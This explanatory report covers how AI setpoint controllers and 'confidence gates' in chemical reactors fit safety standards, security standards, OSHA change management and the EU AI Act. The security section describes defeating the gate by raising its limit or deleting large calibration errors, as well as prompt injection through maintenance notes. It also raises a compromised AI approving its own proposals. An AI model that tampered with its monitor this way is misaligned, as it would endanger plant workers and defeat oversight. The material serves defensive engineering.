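The technology class describes how far engineers can verify the AI. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, while class II requires additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards. For class III, nobody knew of a suitable set of methods when the report appeared. The gate's comparison of 6 °C with a limit of 2 °C is class I, but the neural networks that produce the 6 °C are more likely to be class II or III. The classification does not settle which class a large language model belongs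 to, but a company would probably struggle to argue for anything better than class III today.

A class III controller at level C is therefore difficult to justify, although a technical report can't forbid it. At level D, existing methods are sufficient whatever the class. This is a strong reason to put fixed limits around a language model even if it has a confidence gate.

At usage levels A to C, the classification also requires any learning to happen offline during development. The controller that Tan and colleagues refitted after each batch would not meet this condition unless engineers checked and released each new version before use. The same applies to a gate that recalibrates itself.

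The hazard analysis should also determine the test data. TR 5469 suggests checking that the data include every relevant scenario from the analysis, with all reasonable variations. For the example reactor, this means start-ups, a stuck cooling valve, a fouled jacket and a faulty thermometer, each with different feeds and starting temperatures. Tests can include rare but severe events more often than they occur in the plant, in proportion to their risk. The coverage figure from such a test will differ from the plant's yearly average, so engineers should report coverage separately for each scenario.

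The report's advice on monitoring nearly describes a confidence gate. It covers uncertainty estimates from ensembles and dropout, and warns that a model's confidence needs careful calibration and that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. For systems that respond slowly, the monitor should act while the system can still reach a safe state. The report also warns against setting limits too tightly, because the AI's behaviour then simply mimics the limiter. This happened in some of Rosenthal's runs.

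ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this advice into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The series is still in development. The comment period on a committee draft of part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. Part 3 contains examples of application, so it may be the most useful part of the series for a company trying to classify a gate.

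### Letting requests into the control system

Many companies keep the control system closed to outside software. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, recommends a way to open it. Its Open Architecture, in recommendation NE 175, adds a separate path through which monitoring and optimisation software can read plant data without changes to the existing control system. A later recommendation, NE 178, also allows such software to request a change in the plant (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024, *Modelling of NOA Verification of Request Concept*). Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists related recommendations on information models, security gateways and servers that collect the data.

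A verification of request resembles a confidence gate, but the two check different things.

| Step | Confidence gate | Verification of request |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Takes the AI's proposal and the data behind it | Takes a request from software outside the core control system |
| Check | Estimates how wrong the forecast could be | Checks whether the request is permissible |
| Decide | Permits, reduces or refuses the action | Passes the request on or rejects it |
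| After a refusal | Hands control to a fallback | Leaves the plant under its existing control |

A request for 88 °C looks the same whether the forecast behind it could be off by 1 °C or 6 °C. A company that wants both checks could include the uncertainty in the request and apply the gate's limit during verification. The uncertainty estimate shouldn't come only from the AI making the request, because an overconfident or compromised AI could then approve its own proposals. Calculating it on the control system's side, from the plant's record of past errors, would be safer.

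*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The significant risks listed in the guidance include bypasses of safety processes and process models that drift over time.

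The guidance also advises against using language models to make safety decisions in these environments. This would rule out a language model that controls a trip. A model that proposes a setpoint of 82 °C to a conventional loop, backed by an independent trip, is easier to defend because other equipment makes the safety decision. Using a language model as the gate is much closer to what the agencies warn against, and the language-model judge's poor results in the simulated acetone plant are another reason to avoid doing so.

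### Protecting the gate from attack

IEC 62443 is the main family of standards for the security of industrial control systems. A company divides its equipment into zones with similar security needs and controls the connections between zones, called conduits. It then sets a target security level for each zone, from 1 for protection against accidental misuse to 4 for protection against attackers with extensive resources. For the example reactor, the AI, the ordinary control system and the safety system should be in separate zones, with no connection that lets the AI write to the safety system. IEC 61511 also requires a security risk assessment of the safety system.

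The gate gives attackers new targets. Raising its limit from 2 to 20 °C practically switches it off, although the display still shows it as active. Tampering with calibration data is harder to notice. In the earlier example, the half-width of a 95% interval was the 190th smallest of 199 past errors. If an attacker deletes the 20 largest errors, the half-width becomes the 171st smallest of the remaining 179. The interval is still labeled 95%, but its actual coverage is about 86%. The company should therefore protect the calibration records and the digital twin as carefully as the limit itself.

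*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* warns that language models are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text the model reads and the model follows them. In a plant, that text could be a maintenance note or an equipment description. The tutorial recommends a clear boundary between office and plant networks. It also treats it as essential to log every proposal, along with its context, the check's result and the outcome. Such a log would also help with the accident investigations that process safety law requires.

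### Is retraining a change that needs review?

OSHA's rule requires a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the company must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. It must also inform and train the affected staff before the changed process starts up. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the original design specification.

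Installing the AI is clearly a change, but the rule, which dates from 1992, does not settle whether retraining it is also a change. If the design specification names a particular version of the model, every retraining changes the design. If the specification lists only the inputs, the permitted range and the tests to pass, a company could argue, though weakly, that a retrained model is a replacement in kind. Two pumps with the same specification behave almost identically, but a retrained network may behave very differently than the old one in a situation the tests did not cover.

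Treating every retraining as a major change would not work either. Gao and colleagues had to retrain every ten days. At that rate, a plant with 50 models would need about 1,800 reviews a year, and staff would soon approve them without reading them.

A reasonable compromise is to review the retraining procedure thoroughly once, then use it for each routine update. A good basis for this is the tutorial on language-model agents, which recommends fixing the model version, logging it with every decision, and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update. Acceptance depends on whether the new proposals pass the validator, because a change in wording, or the lack of one, doesn't show whether a proposal is bad.

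Engineers should also replay recorded proposals through the old and new versions of a gate and compare the verdicts. Suppose 12 verdicts out of 2,000 change, three of them from refusal to permission. An engineer can examine all 12 in an afternoon and should start with those three. The new model's average error might have improved even if all three were mistakes.

Changing the gate's threshold always needs review, because the threshold determines what the AI may do. Suppose a looser threshold allows more production but reduces the share of bad proposals the gate stops from 99% to 97%. Demands on the example reactor's safety system would triple, from 0.105 to 0.315 a year. Without the relief valve, accidents would rise from about 5 to 14 in 10,000 years. A stricter threshold also needs review, because the gate would refuse more proposals and could block a protective feed cut.

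The gate can also become looser when no one has changed the threshold. If a calm summer adds many small errors to the calibration list, the margin might shrink from 2.4 to 1.8 °C, and the gate would allow setpoints it had blocked in spring. Engineers should therefore approve both the calibration rule and a minimum margin. The table shows one way a company could sort these changes, although no regulator requires it.

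| Change | Suggested review |
|---|---|
| Routine retraining with the same data sources and limits | Approved procedure, with an engineer checking changed verdicts |
| Recalibration that keeps the margin above its minimum | Approved procedure and a log entry |
| Higher threshold, smaller minimum margin or wider setpoint range | Full review, including the risk analysis |
| Lower threshold | Review of the additional refusals and the fallback |
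| New sensor, feedstock or type of model | Full review with new test and calibration data |

A language model from an outside provider may change without notice. If the company can't lock the version, it can't show that the model it reviewed is the one now running the reactor. Koelemij wants change management to cover data sources as well as models, and wants periodic reassessment, because an AI that passed validation may not stay valid as the plant changes.

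Seveso III requires a company to review its safety documents, update them where necessary, and inform the authority of those updates before making a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. Routine retraining would rarely have such an effect, but giving the AI control of the feed rate as well as the temperature might.

### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to high-risk systems. The setpoint AI's classification depends partly on whether it is a safety component, which the 2024 text defines as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. On a broad reading, the setpoint AI meets this definition because a bad setpoint can lead to a runaway reaction.

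But a safety component is high-risk only in two cases. The first is when it is used in the operation of listed critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but not chemical manufacturing. The second is when it is part of a product that falls under specified EU safety laws and needs an independent conformity assessment. Pressure equipment is among those products, so a supplier that sells a pressure vessel with a built-in AI protection device needs legal advice. A company that adds a setpoint AI to an existing chemical reactor is probably outside the high-risk category. It is less clear whether a plant that processes gas for the public supply is also outside it.

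The gate may be closer to a safety component than the AI it checks is. For critical infrastructure, the Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect people or equipment but that the infrastructure can function without. A confidence gate is meant to protect, and a plant can run without one. If a gas supply plant's gate uses learned models, the company should assess it separately from the controller.

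*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that builds its own high-risk AI and puts it into service under its own name has a provider's duties, which include risk management, human oversight and suitable accuracy.

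The Act is more specific about retraining than OSHA's rule. When a high-risk system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the initial conformity assessment are not substantial modifications. An unplanned change that affects compliance counts as one and can require a new assessment. A retraining procedure with fixed tests and limits fits this approach well, even in plants where the Act's high-risk rules don't apply.

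### Should a regulator prescribe a number?

None of the published laws and standards described here prescribes how confident an AI must be before it may change a setpoint, or how to test its calibration. The AI Act comes closest. It requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the providers define in advance, but lets them choose thresholds that suit the system's purpose. TR 5469 mentions limits on estimated uncertainty as possible acceptance criteria, but also leaves the values to the developer. TS 22440 could be more specific once it is finished.

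A fixed threshold would be easy to inspect and harder to relax under the kind of production pressure that staff faced at Texas City. A company that sets its own threshold can always find a reason to accept 95% when requiring 99% would reduce production.

However, a plant could comply with a 95% confidence rule and still have a poor gate. Lawal and colleagues found that the actual coverage of 95% intervals can fall far below 95% in unfamiliar conditions. The right confidence level also depends on the action and on how much harm a mistake could do.

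The objections apply more strongly to a number for the AI's confidence than to one for the gate's performance. Safety integrity levels are a useful precedent. Each company works out how much risk reduction it needs, then has to show that its equipment provides it, so plants don't all have to meet the same failure probability. A regulator could treat gates the same way by asking what share of bad proposals the gate stops in each operating regime.

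The company could claim that a gate in an ordinary control system reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. To support that claim, the gate must stop at least 90% of bad proposals. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test the gate on 29 separate bad proposals and find that it stops them all. If it misses one, they would need 46 in total. A digital twin can supply that many for setpoint changes, start-ups and cooling faults, but only for hazards somebody has thought of. The test would also need to limit how many good proposals the gate may refuse, because otherwise a gate that refused everything would pass.
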